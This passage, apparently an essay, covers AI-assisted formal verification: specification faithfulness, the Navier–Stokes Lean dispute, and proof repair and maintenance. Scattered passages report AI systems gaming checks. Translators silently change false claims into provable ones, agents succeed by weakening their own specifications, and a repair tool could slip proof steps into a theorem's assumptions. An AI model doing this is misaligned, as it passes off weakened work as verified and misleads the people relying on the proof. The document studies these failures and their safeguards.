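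The specification also places no limit on running time. For a million numbers in random order, insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. Adding a line to `Sorts` cannot exclude insertion sort, because Lean treats two functions as equal if they return the same output for every input. The two sorts are therefore the same function in Lean's logic, and any theorem about one holds for the other. Proving something about speed requires changing the program model, for example by having the function return a count of its comparisons along with the list. Proving something about memory use requires a similar change, because `Sorts` is true of both a program that sorts in place and one that makes many copies of the list.

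### Buzzard's tests and OpenAI's 722 papers

Mathematicians face the same problem when an announcement ends with "and the proof is checked in Lean". On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Benjamin Friedman notes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the company's models had spent an average of three hours on each result. Five weeks after the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs the Xena blog, listed four questions to ask before relying on Lean code, especially when AI wrote it.

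His first question is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. His example is a definition much like this one:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n x y z : ℕ, 2 < n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

A Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem can compile and still be false if it doesn't require x, y and z to be positive, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this quickly, and no prover could prove the statement.

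His second question is whether the code compiles on someone else's machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

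Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the files covered the main theorems, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. He has no reason to think that the other files would fail his tests, though in many cases nobody had yet run them. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code, so the written papers do need some check.

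Comparing statements is much harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem at the time, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. Axiom Math's theorem on the finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

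A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions it uses. If the code defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. The proof is much weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad. For example, if an entry in the list accepted every group of a certain size, the theorem would be easier to prove and would establish less.

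### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The best-known dispute about a formalization concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed somewhere becomes infinite within a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, and published a paper and a Lean formalization. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents produced the proof.

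*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that they differ. The paper illustrates the problem with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without being asked to repair anything. Lean accepted the result, so the theorem is proved, but the written proof is still wrong.

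In OpenAI's paper, Lemma 8.6 includes a bound on a function that solves a certain equation. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies:

1. The paper's terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, where |k| is the size of the frequency.
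2. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink with the fourth power, which takes one more derivative of the input.
3. A series of this kind has a finite sum for any power above 2, so both choices work.

Requiring an extra derivative makes the Lean theorem weaker. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) discusses the same pair of statements and points out that comparing them reveals the difference, but compiling the Lean code cannot.

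A second mismatch is larger. The paper bounds a term involving the fluid's pressure using only a measure of the velocity's size. The Lean bound also involves the velocity's gradient and has a different proof. Neither bound is clearly stronger. The Lean version holds at every moment, while the paper's may fail on a negligible set of moments.

These findings do not cast doubt on the Lean theorem. Lean accepted its proof, and Bastounis and colleagues write that the code shows the theorem to be correct. They object to treating the Lean code as a check of the written paper. If a lemma in the paper were false, the Lean proof could still succeed by avoiding it. According to Reed (2026) in El-Balad.com, Hansen told reporters that the team was not calling the written proof either wrong or correct. Circelli complained that formalization was "trying to replace peer review".

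Reed's article of 8 October contains no reply from OpenAI. OpenAI describes its *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository as formalizing the "results presented in" the papers, which is a partial defense because a result can have more than one proof. The Lean code is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 from the paper still has to check its written proof.

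There is also disagreement about whether the theorem answers the right question. The Lean theorem concerns a fluid under an external force carefully chosen for the proof, but most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. The official problem, which the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000, allows a force in one of its options, so OpenAI's proof settles the problem as written. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre as saying that "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not" settled. Three other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. If the problem was meant to be about fluids without an external force, the Clay Institute's specification was wrong for 26 years before anyone exploited the error.

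### What the hardness theorem assumes

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Their proof concerns an imaginary textbook that lists every polynomial with whole-number coefficients in a fixed number of variables. The author picks one of them, p, and makes three moves:

1. The author defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
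2. The author defines r as 1/(n + 1).
3. The author says that (r + 1)² obviously equals r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. For some polynomials the equation has a solution for every n, so the smallest exception that the text refers to does not exist.

No algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether the number the author defined exists. For any computer program, there is an equation with nine unknowns that has a solution for n exactly when the program stops on input n. The number then exists only if the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem, deciding whether a given program stops on a given input, could not decide this for every program. Bastounis and colleagues construct harder versions without limit by adding more variables and more layers of "for every" and "there is".

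The argument requires a translator that handles every polynomial in the list and always answers, either with a faithful translation or by saying that none exists. The theorem does not rule out a translator that may answer "I don't know". The argument also requires the translator to decide whether n exists before translating. A translator could instead write "if n is the smallest such number, then…" for every polynomial, which is easy to do mechanically. This conditional shows the reader the assumption that n exists, though one can object that the textbook took n's existence for granted and the conditional does not.

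The theorem therefore covers only the worst case and does not show how often translations of ordinary texts go wrong. People translating such a textbook by hand would face the same difficulty.

The paper's practical examples are more worrying. For the equation x + y = n, every n has the solution x = n and y = 0, so the number in the textbook doesn't exist. In simplified form, a Lean translation could be:

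```lean
noncomputable def n₀ : Nat := sInf {n | ∀ x y : Nat, x + y ≠ n}
```

`sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore sets `n₀` to 0 and r to 1, and accepts the algebra.

Bastounis and colleagues also recount Meta's announcement that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations. In its paper, Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through that book and could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but AI systems did most of the checking.

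### Where software specifications come from

Mathematicians usually start from a precise statement in a paper, but programmers often have nothing comparable, and every source they can use instead is incomplete.

| Source | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | correct answers for some inputs | all other inputs |
| Standards documents | rules that many programs share | details the prose leaves open, often including limits on time and memory |
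| Reference implementation | an answer for every input | which of its behavior is intentional |
| Security definition | what an attacker must not be able to do | attacks outside its model of the attacker |
| A user's request | the purpose of the program | most of the details |

Tests and fuzz tests are the easiest to turn into theorems. But a fuzz test that only checks for crashes becomes a theorem that the code doesn't crash, which a function that does nothing would satisfy.

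A reference implementation has the opposite problem, because it specifies too much, and a specification that copies it faithfully includes its bugs. In Python 3.6, dictionaries kept their entries in insertion order as a side effect of a new storage method, but the language did not guarantee that order until version 3.7. A specification copied from version 3.6 would have required the accidental order, while one that left the order open would have allowed changes that broke programs relying on it.

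The sources for a specification can also conflict. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a published algorithm called Raft to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A model of another system, ZooKeeper, stored the votes it received in a set and so kept old votes, which the real program overwrites. The textbook version might satisfy someone studying the algorithm, but an engineer looking for bugs in Etcd needs a model of its code.

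Security definitions take the most expertise to write, because they have to describe an attacker. The proofs about Signal's protocol cover an attacker who steals keys, but not one who reads messages over someone's shoulder. Experts wrote such definitions long before AI provers existed, and many protocols can share them, so a security proof can start from a better specification than a proof about an ordinary business application.

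The user's request is the source closest to what people meant, but also the least precise. *The Specification Spectrum* compares working from a request to how programmers use libraries, reading a short description and a few function names and guessing the rest. With AI-written code, the model has to guess what the person wanted.

A request such as "remove duplicate customers from this list" leaves many questions open. Two entries might have the same email address but different names. The program could keep the older entry, the newer one or a combination of both, and whoever writes the specification has to choose. If an AI system makes that choice and then proves its program correct, the proof shows only that the program matches the system's guess about what the user wanted.

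### Requirements that resist formal statement

For binary search and sorting, the specification is shorter than the program. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for messy, real-world applications, a complete specification is often longer than the code and can be harder to write.

Whether a user interface works depends on what people notice and understand, so a requirement like "The delete button must be easy to find" has no mathematical definition. Designers can instead require a minimum size or a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between text and background. A prover could establish that a button meets these limits, but the button may still be hard to find if it is where users don't look.

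Outside services are hard to specify because someone else controls them. Suppose a shop's program asks a payment company to charge a card and receives no answer within ten seconds. The charge may or may not have gone through. If the program tries again, the customer may pay twice, and if it gives up, the customer may have paid for an order that never ships. A proof that each order leads to exactly one charge needs an assumption about the payment company, such as that it recognizes a repeated order number. That assumption comes from the company's documentation, and the company can change its service at any time. Databases and open-source libraries raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

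Performance requirements usually concern a whole system under realistic use. Whether 95% of requests finish within 200 milliseconds, for example, depends on the hardware, the network and how many people use the system at once. A proof can show that a program takes at most a certain number of steps, but converting steps into milliseconds requires a model of the processor's caches and of every other program on the machine, so measurement is normally a better tool.

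Requirements also change because people learn what they want by using the software. A team building a booking system may start with the specification "never sell the same room twice", which is clear and has a natural proof. The team may discover only after launch that this requirement is wrong, because some guests cancel and hotels therefore want to sell more rooms than they have.

People can still verify the stable parts of such a program. They can write exact specifications for the payment calculation, the access rules and the code that reads files, and rely on tests for the screens and the outside services.

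### Checking a specification before relying on it

Several checks can find faults in a specification, and each suits different faults.

The easiest check is to look for counterexamples. For sorting, someone can check that the specification accepts `[1, 2, 3]` as the answer for the input `[3, 1, 2]` and rejects wrong answers such as `[]`, `[1, 2]`, `[3, 2, 1]` and `[1, 2, 2]`. A specification that rejects the right answer is false, and one that accepts a wrong answer is too weak. To test for vacuity, they look for at least one realistic input that meets the preconditions. If they find none, an AI prover can try to derive a contradiction from the preconditions alone, which would have exposed the hypothesis 3ˣ = 5 at once. Refuted benchmark statements show that provers also find false specifications during ordinary work.

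Mutation starts from the program instead. Someone makes a small deliberate change to verified code and checks whether the new version still meets the specification. In the Dafny binary search, one such change replaces `lo := mid + 1` with `lo := mid + 2`. Searching for 5 in `[1, 3, 5]` then skips the last element and returns −1, so the specification correctly rules out the change.

Another change is to divide by 3 instead of 2 when computing `mid`. The same invariant holds and the proof still succeeds, but in the list `[7, 7]` the search now returns position 0 instead of position 1. The specification doesn't determine which position to return when a value appears twice. It also doesn't require the search to be fast, because the proof succeeds even when the divisor is 1,000, and in an array of fewer than 1,000 elements that version checks the elements one at a time from left to right.

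Whether these are faults depends on what the caller needs, which a person has to decide. But mutation narrows the search for missing requirements to a short list of specific questions. Cheap proofs also make it more practical. EUREKA spent about six cents per proof for small programs, so testing 50 altered versions would cost about $3 if refuting a version costs about as much as proving one.

A stricter check compares two specifications with each other. CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark by Thakur, Lee and colleagues, contains 161 programming problems in Lean, each with a specification that the AI system cannot see. The system writes its own specification from a description in English, and then has to prove that the two are equivalent. The theorem has roughly this form:

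```lean
theorem same_requirement (f : List Nat → List Nat) :
    (∀ xs, SpecA f xs) ↔ (∀ xs, SpecB f xs)
```

The proof must show that every possible function `f` meets both the hidden specification and the system's specification, or neither. For sorting, the hidden specification might require the output to be in order and to be a permutation of the input. A system could instead require the output to be in order and to contain each number as often as the input does, which is equivalent. If the system only required the same length and the same set of values, the proof would fail, because `[1, 2, 2]` would be an acceptable answer for `[1, 1, 2]`.

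This test requires a system to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one. It catches specifications that are false, vacuous or too weak, as long as the hidden one is right. But a correct specification still fails if the system cannot find the proof. The language models that Thakur and colleagues tested struggled with the test, though a low score could reflect poor proving as well as poor specifications.

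New software has no hidden specification to compare an AI-written one with. A team could have two AI systems write specifications separately from the same request and then try to prove them equivalent. If the attempt produces a function that meets one specification but not the other, the team can ask the user which behavior was intended. But both systems could misread the request in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a specification that experts have checked.

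Only a human reader can catch a wrong requirement, because the files do not contain what the person had in mind. Good presentation makes this reading easier. When OpenAI published an earlier set of results in August 2026, it listed 12 main theorems with their names and locations in the Lean code. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader checking the translation had 12 statements to read instead of 249 pages. But each statement depends on definitions, which can be long. The trusted lines in the Signal proofs would take weeks to read.

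Asking an AI system to explain a specification in plain language can help, but Bastounis and colleagues warn that this translation may also be unfaithful. Checking concrete cases is safer, because a user who cannot read the Lean definition of sorting can still say whether "Zoe" should come before "adam".

Proofs and Prompts raises a more general objection. Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but thinks accepting them for that reason is close to an appeal to authority, because the reader has not followed the argument. This is a real loss in mathematics, where much of the value lies in understanding. But people who use a compression library have never read its code, so a proof gives them more reason to trust it than they had before, provided that someone competent has read the specification.

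### How well AI systems write specifications

In the results that Tolmach and Klaus collect, statements consistently compile more often than they are right. In one evaluation, an AI agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. If both figures are shares of all the statements, about a third of those that compiled were unfaithful. Formal models of distributed systems such as Etcd scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

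FaithformBench, the source of the 3ˣ = 5 example, tested what happens when the original mathematics is wrong. A faithful translation of a false claim is a false statement, but every specially trained translator in the test sometimes silently changed the claim into something provable. The problem was worst in the translators that did best on correct mathematics. Training may be the cause, because learning mostly from true statements does little to teach a system to preserve errors. This tendency is a serious problem for software, where the specification should expose bugs in the code.

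Faults in AI-written Verus specifications for Rust programs included omitting assumptions about the inputs, accepting wrong outputs and rejecting correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. If 40 of 100 specifications were faulty, and a judge caught 30 of them while accepting all 60 good ones, 10 of the 70 that passed would still be faulty. That rate of one in seven is a useful improvement, but far from the certainty that people associate with a formal proof.

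These figures are hard to apply to the systems of December 2026 because they come from different models and tasks, and models have improved quickly at proving. Models may improve more slowly at writing specifications. Training can automatically reward a proof that Lean accepts, but no program can confirm that a specification matches what someone wanted. Published benchmarks also contain imperfect specifications, as Bursuc and colleagues found in their vericoding tasks.

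An agent that writes both the specification and the proof can succeed by weakening the specification. This is a good reason to separate the two jobs, as AEGIS and AlphaProof Code do.

### Whether the bottleneck has moved

Tolmach and Klaus argue that, as proofs become easier to find, the main difficulty moves to writing specifications, building models and choosing assumptions. Their example is a queue shared by several threads. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, someone has to choose which property to prove, such as that it is memory-safe, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled thread cannot block all the others. They also have to decide whether the program can run out of memory and which operations happen in a single step. A prover cannot make these choices, and a proof of the wrong property is no use. Runtime Verification sells this kind of expertise, so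 it has an interest in the conclusion, but the example is fair.

For small programs, the evidence suggests that getting the specification right is harder than finding the proof. Given a specification, EUREKA proved all but one of VERINA's tasks, usually for a few cents each. Error rates are many times higher when AI systems write the specifications. Paying an engineer just to read a specification also costs far more than the tokens for the proof.

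Finding the proof is still a serious obstacle for larger programs. EasyProver left most of the explicit contracts in AEGIS unproved, and the agents in Vero failed on the hardest projects, although they had every specification from the start. Newer models and longer searches will do better, but these results show that finding proofs is a bottleneck in addition to the one Tolmach and Klaus describe.

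Their historical example, seL4, is also less clear than it looks. They cite it as a case in which years of expert work on the specification came first, but the seL4 team spent far longer on the proofs than on designing and writing the kernel. That is why AI provers make such a difference to projects of this kind.

In their work on compiled libraries, Anthropic and Theorem reused existing fuzz tests as specifications, so nobody had to write a new description of each library. "The program never crashes" is a good specification to reuse because almost everyone wants it and it means the same thing for every program. It is harder to specify that an XML library reads a document correctly, or that a shop charges the right price.

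How far the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications depends on the property being verified. For the absence of crashes, the specification takes little work and the proof takes most of it. The reverse is true for a small function with particular behavior, while large systems need a great deal of both. A direct test would compare the hours people spend writing and reading specifications with the hours they spend directing and repairing proofs, but published projects rarely report either.

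## Keeping proofs valid when software changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. When someone changes the code, the proof assistant has to check the proof again, and the check can fail even if the new program is just as correct as the old one.

### How a harmless edit breaks a proof

Suppose a programmer takes the function `twice` and moves its addition into a helper:

```lean
def addSelf (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

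def twice (n : Nat) : Nat := addSelf n

theorem twice_correct (n : Nat) : twice n = 2 * n := by
  unfold twice
  omega
```

The theorem is still true, but its old proof fails. `unfold twice` now produces `addSelf n` instead of `n + n`, and `omega` does not expand the definition of `addSelf`. Changing the first line of the proof to `unfold twice addSelf` repairs it.

In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) measured how often this happens. They made 458 small changes to VERINA's programs and used Lean to prove each new version equivalent to the old one. Then they rechecked the existing proofs without altering them. The table shows the share that still passed.

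| Change to the program | Human-written proofs | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Give the function's body a local name | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole body into a helper | 2.2% | 24.0% |
| Move one branch into a helper | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| Swap operands, as in `a + b` to `b + a` | 18.2% | 57.6% |
| Negate a condition and swap its branches | 66.7% | 87.5% |

The columns cover different tasks, but the AI-written proofs also survived more often on the 21 tasks that had both kinds of proof (62.4% compared with 43.5%). Those 21 programs are short and not recursive, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

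The way a proof is written affects which program changes will break it. Some proofs contained a line like `have h : twice n = n + n := rfl`. Lean checks this line by evaluating both sides, so adding a helper does not break it. Proofs with such a line still worked after the helper changes on all six tasks where they occurred, compared with six of 31 tasks for other proofs. But the same line fails if the programmer rewrites `n + n` as `n * 2`, because evaluation alone does not show that the two are equal. The original proof, `unfold twice` followed by `omega`, still works after that change.

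Most of the broken proofs were easy to fix. Adding the helper's name, as in the example, repaired 109 of the 139 failures where Mandiga and Li could try it.

### Invariants that become false

Other changes require a new idea. For example, a programmer might change the Dafny binary search so that `hi` is the last position still to be searched instead of the position just after it. The search then starts with `hi` at `a.Length - 1`, and the postconditions stay the same.

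The old invariant requires every element from `hi` onward to be larger than the key. This is now false at the start whenever the last element is not larger than the key, so it cannot be proved. The new invariant must cover only the elements after `hi` and allow `hi` to be −1, its starting value for an empty array.

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes this problem in a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims memory no longer in use. If objects are never updated, they can point only to older objects. An update can make an old object point to a new one, so supporting updates made the collector's old invariant false. OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped replace the invariant under human supervision. The final theorem, about the structure of the objects a program can still reach, stayed the same.

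### Solvers that fail after harmless edits

In Dafny and Verus, a proof can fail although neither the program's behavior nor its invariants have changed, because the solver takes a different route. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, explain one cause with a small problem:

```
for every x:  f(x + 1) > f(x)
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

These facts contradict each other, and the solver can show this by applying the rule in the first line to 0, 1 and 2. Without the last line there would be no contradiction, and the solver could go on applying the rule forever. Solvers therefore limit how deep a chain of applications can go. Here `f(0)` has depth 0, each application adds 1, and a limit of 3 is just enough.

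If we add a second rule, that f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x) for every x, the verifier makes each use of it add 3 to the depth because it creates more new terms. The solver can then reach `f(2)` at depth 2 by using the first rule twice, or at depth 3 by using the second rule once. From depth 2 it can apply the first rule once more and finish the proof, but from depth 3 the limit blocks that step and the solver stops without a proof. Whether it finds the proof therefore depends on the order in which it explores the possibilities.

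Cebeci and colleagues changed Z3, a widely used solver, so that it always counts the shallowest route. On a set of problems known to be unstable, the change reduced switching between "proved" and "unknown" by 94%, but timeouts by only 2%.

Timeouts can also depend on trivial details. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, shuffled the statements in solver problems and timed 60,000 of the resulting versions. In random samples, between 0% and 9% of the problems were unstable, meaning roughly that their running times varied by at least as much as the average time, or that only some versions timed out. Among hard problems from one kind of bug-finding tool, 29% were unstable with the solver Z3.

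Verus projects seem to do better. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) found no unstable proof obligations among 363 from the key-value store IronKV, and five among 1,472 from the storage system Splinter. But a project passes only if every obligation does. If each of Splinter's five unstable obligations had an independent 20% chance of failing after an edit, about two-thirds of edits would cause at least one failure.

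Langley, who has some familiarity with solver-based languages, writes that users learn to arrange everything around the solver and "end up serving a complex and fickle god". According to *Sundance* (2026), which presents a deliberately small solver, existing remedies for instability help but none fully solves it.

Lean's kernel avoids this problem because it checks a finished proof without searching. But projects normally store tactics, which Lean runs again when it rebuilds a file. According to slides from Lean (2026), the `grind` tactic uses E-matching, the technique behind Cebeci and colleagues' example.

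### New versions of the tools

A proof can also break when the proof assistant changes, even if the program doesn't. CLEVER was only about a year old, but Ganguly and colleagues could translate only 143 of its 161 tasks to Lean 4.32, the version EasyProver used. The other 18 were excluded before any proof search began. EasyProver resolved 113 of the 143 translated tasks, or 79%.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that Lean benchmarks can stop compiling within months, and that a quick fix can change what a statement means. In one benchmark, the original version defined a "perfect set" using closures and cluster points, while a later version used Mathlib's definition. Someone must confirm that such a replacement is faithful, which is the same work as checking a new specification.

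Many projects avoid this problem by staying on one version of Lean and Mathlib. *Lean Refactor* (2026) explains that research projects depend so closely on particular versions that changing them breaks compilation. But a team that never upgrades also misses fixes, including those made to Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026.

Verus changes quickly too. *KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers had to update the proofs of one operating-system component eight times in six months to keep up with Verus. One release started requiring an explicit measure where older proofs had none. Changes to loop syntax forced revisions to more than 400 lines of a benchmark of small programs.

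### Langley's Zstandard decoder

In July 2026 Langley argued that AI systems could take over much of this work. Once a theorem's statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists, so an AI system can replace any proof that a code change breaks, and engineers need not spend much effort making proofs easy to repair.

He tried this kind of automation on a Lean decoder for Zstandard, a compression format. Part of the decoder builds a table of states, each with a symbol, a number of bits to read and a starting value. Adding the value of the bits read to the starting value gives the next state. In his example with 16 states, five have the symbol B. They lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, which together cover every state exactly once.

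The theorem establishes this for every symbol that occurs and every table the function builds. It also guarantees that the table has the right size, each symbol has the right number of states, and the decoder never moves to a state outside the table. Several AI models proved the theorem in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to rewrite the code that builds the table because its imperative style made it hard to reason about.

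The experiment supports Langley's claim that AI systems can write such proofs cheaply. It does not test whether they can repair proofs after the software changes, because he reports proofs for only one version of the decoder.

His premise that the statement stays the same holds for refactoring, where the program should behave as before. A new feature usually changes the specification, and a person then has to reread it, however good the prover is.

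The system that repairs a proof must also be unable to weaken the theorem. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) notes that Isabelle's kernel checks any files it receives and keeps no record of which parts the developer allowed a tool to edit. A tool could add a missing proof step to the theorem's assumptions, and the kernel would accept the result. In Lean, Comparator prevents this by checking that the theorem's statement is unchanged.

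Langley himself names two exceptions to his argument. One is proof engineering, which means organizing proofs so that they are easier to update. Mandiga and Li's results suggest that proof engineering matters less than it used to, because simple edits repaired most of the proofs they tried. But Langley also suspects that the effort may grow quickly in larger systems.

His decoder shows how the effects of a change could spread through the code. Some blocks store a single byte and the number of times to repeat it. Before the code can read that byte, Lean requires a proof that the block is not empty. That proof relies on a theorem that such blocks always contain one byte. If a later version of the format allowed empty ones, the theorem would become false, and an AI system could not fix this by finding a better proof. Every piece of code that relied on the theorem would have to be revised.

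The other exception is a checker that runs out of memory, because writing a proof again doesn't help if the checker can't finish checking it. This happened when he tried to prove that machine code matched a Lean function. An example that counts the 1s in a binary number needed more memory than his computer had. The method worked for tiny functions, but neither he nor several AI models could get it to scale further.

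### Automatic proof repair

Researchers were working on proof repair before language models could write long proofs. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2020) defines it as automatically updating proofs when a program or specification changes. Its tool, PUMPKIN Pi, handles changes to data types in Rocq. If a project replaced its own `Stack` type with ordinary lists, for example, `empty` would correspond to the empty list and `push` to adding an element at the front. The tool uses a correspondence like this to convert the old proof terms, then suggests readable tactics for them.

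This works well when the old and new types contain the same information, but most software changes lack such an exact correspondence. AI agents are more flexible because they can try a new argument. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes ACDC, which fixes bugs in a verified compiler and then updates the compiler's correctness proofs. Its developers knew of no earlier system in which an automatic code repair also triggered a proof repair.

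In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a harder case, concurrent programs. They removed proofs from programs written in Verus and gave the agents 20 minutes to restore them without changing the code or the specifications. With GPT-5.6 Luna, four agent systems filled 75% to 85% of 75 separate gaps. When the researchers removed all the selected proofs from a module at once, the agents completed only 29% to 47% of 17 modules. Success at restoring one proof is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can repair a module after a change that breaks many.

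### KVerus and the CortenMM memory manager

KVerus, the system that Liu and colleagues built, has produced proofs for a real project. Asterinas is an operating-system kernel written in Rust, and CortenMM is the part that manages its memory. A typical CortenMM proof in their benchmark uses about 14 lemmas, often from other files and without any comments. KVerus gathers this material before asking a language model for a proof:

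1. It maps which functions, types and specifications depend on which others. Starting from the function to be verified, it follows these links up to three steps and collects what it finds.
2. It builds a searchable collection of lemmas. If a lemma has no description, the language model writes one from its preconditions and postconditions.
3. It collects guidance from the current Verus documentation, and developers can add recent changes that the documentation does not yet cover.
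4. The model writes a proof using this material, and Verus checks it.
5. If the check fails, KVerus classifies the error, looks up the relevant guidance and asks the model for a correction, up to ten times.

In CortenMM, KVerus verified 23 functions that previously had no proofs. The 1,387 lines it wrote, including six new lemmas, made up 21.0% of the module's proof code. Asterinas's developers reviewed and accepted the work.

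Using Claude Sonnet 4.0, KVerus proved 183 of 359 tasks (51.0%) across three repository benchmarks. The same model proved only 16 (4.5%) when given Verus's error messages but none of the collected material. A task counted as proved if any of three runs succeeded. On CortenMM alone, KVerus proved 52 of 166 tasks (31.3%). It proved seven without the lemma collection and ten without the dependency map.

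The guidance on Verus also helped KVerus handle upgrades. KVerus verified 254 of 313 small programs with the March 2025 release of Verus and 251 with the August release, while an older system, AutoVerus, fell from 234 to 178. These tests measure whether a system can write proofs for a new release, which is useful for maintenance but different from repairing a project's existing proofs.

Liu and colleagues still want people to review every proof, partly because a failed proof can mean that the specification is wrong. For example, one specification described how CortenMM skips an empty part of its tree of memory pages while locking a range. KVerus repeatedly failed to prove it safe because the specification allowed the process to move beyond the range it was supposed to lock and try to read the parent of the tree's root. A human expert added the missing conditions.

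They also want proofs that people can maintain. For one set of seven invariants, KVerus wrote more than 100 lines, and an expert later proved the same invariants in 34. A shorter proof gives CortenMM's developers less to search when they have to find out whether a failure comes from the code, the specification or Verus. Langley would reply that length hardly matters if an AI system makes the next repair too, which seems right for a proof nobody reads.

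### The cost of rechecking and proving again

Checking finished proofs can be fast even for a large library. At the speed con-leche achieved on Mathlib, the Signal proofs' 6.5 million lines of Lean would take a little over four minutes to check. This estimate assumes that both sets of proofs take equally long to check per line, but proofs about machine code may take much longer.

Rebuilding from source takes longer because Lean has to run the tactics again. It can also take far more memory, as Buzzard found with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. There are few published figures for time and memory at this scale. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) puts Mizar's library at 3.7 million lines and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs at 4.8 million, and notes that researchers have written little about maintaining such large libraries.

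A small edit rarely requires a full rebuild, because Lean can recheck only the changed file and the files that depend on it. This is quick unless almost every file depends on the changed one. If a proof is about a specific binary, a new compiler version can change instructions throughout the program, so most of the proof may need work even if the source code is the same.

The cost of new proofs depends mainly on how many break. Suppose a project has 1,000 proof obligations, each costing 10 cents to prove again, and makes 250 releases a year:

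| Share of proofs that break | Cost per release | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $1,250 |
| 100% | $100 | $25,000 |

EUREKA spent about ten cents per proof on obligations from real software. Harder proofs cost more and take longer. Repeating Aria's 380-hour run on Iris for every weekly release would require more than two agents running continuously. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes using parallel coding agents to port the verified compiler CompCert to the Lean proof assistant in six weeks. That is reasonable for a one-time port but too slow for a routine release.

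The time it takes to find a new proof can matter more than the price. If attackers are already exploiting a bug, a team cannot wait days for a proof before releasing a fix, so users would run an unverified version until the proof was ready.

### Costs that nobody has measured

No published study appears to have followed a verified project through a year of ordinary commits and recorded how much work it took to keep the proofs valid. Mandiga and Li tested mechanical edits to small functions, and they note that their survival rates do not measure the work of maintenance. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted proofs that already worked, so their agents never had to discover that a change had made an invariant false. Liu and colleagues counted CortenMM's updates to new versions of Verus, but not the hours or tokens each took.

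Researchers could replay a project's commits in order and have an agent repair the proofs after each one. They would need to record failed repairs, computing costs and the time people spent helping. They should also count the commits that changed a specification, because a person has to review those changes even if the agent repairs every proof.

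## Whether cheaper proofs will make verification ordinary

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would turn formal verification from a specialty of research projects into a normal part of software engineering. His reasoning was economic. For most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would prevent them, so companies accept the bugs. He thought AI was about to change this, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

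1. AI makes proofs cheap.
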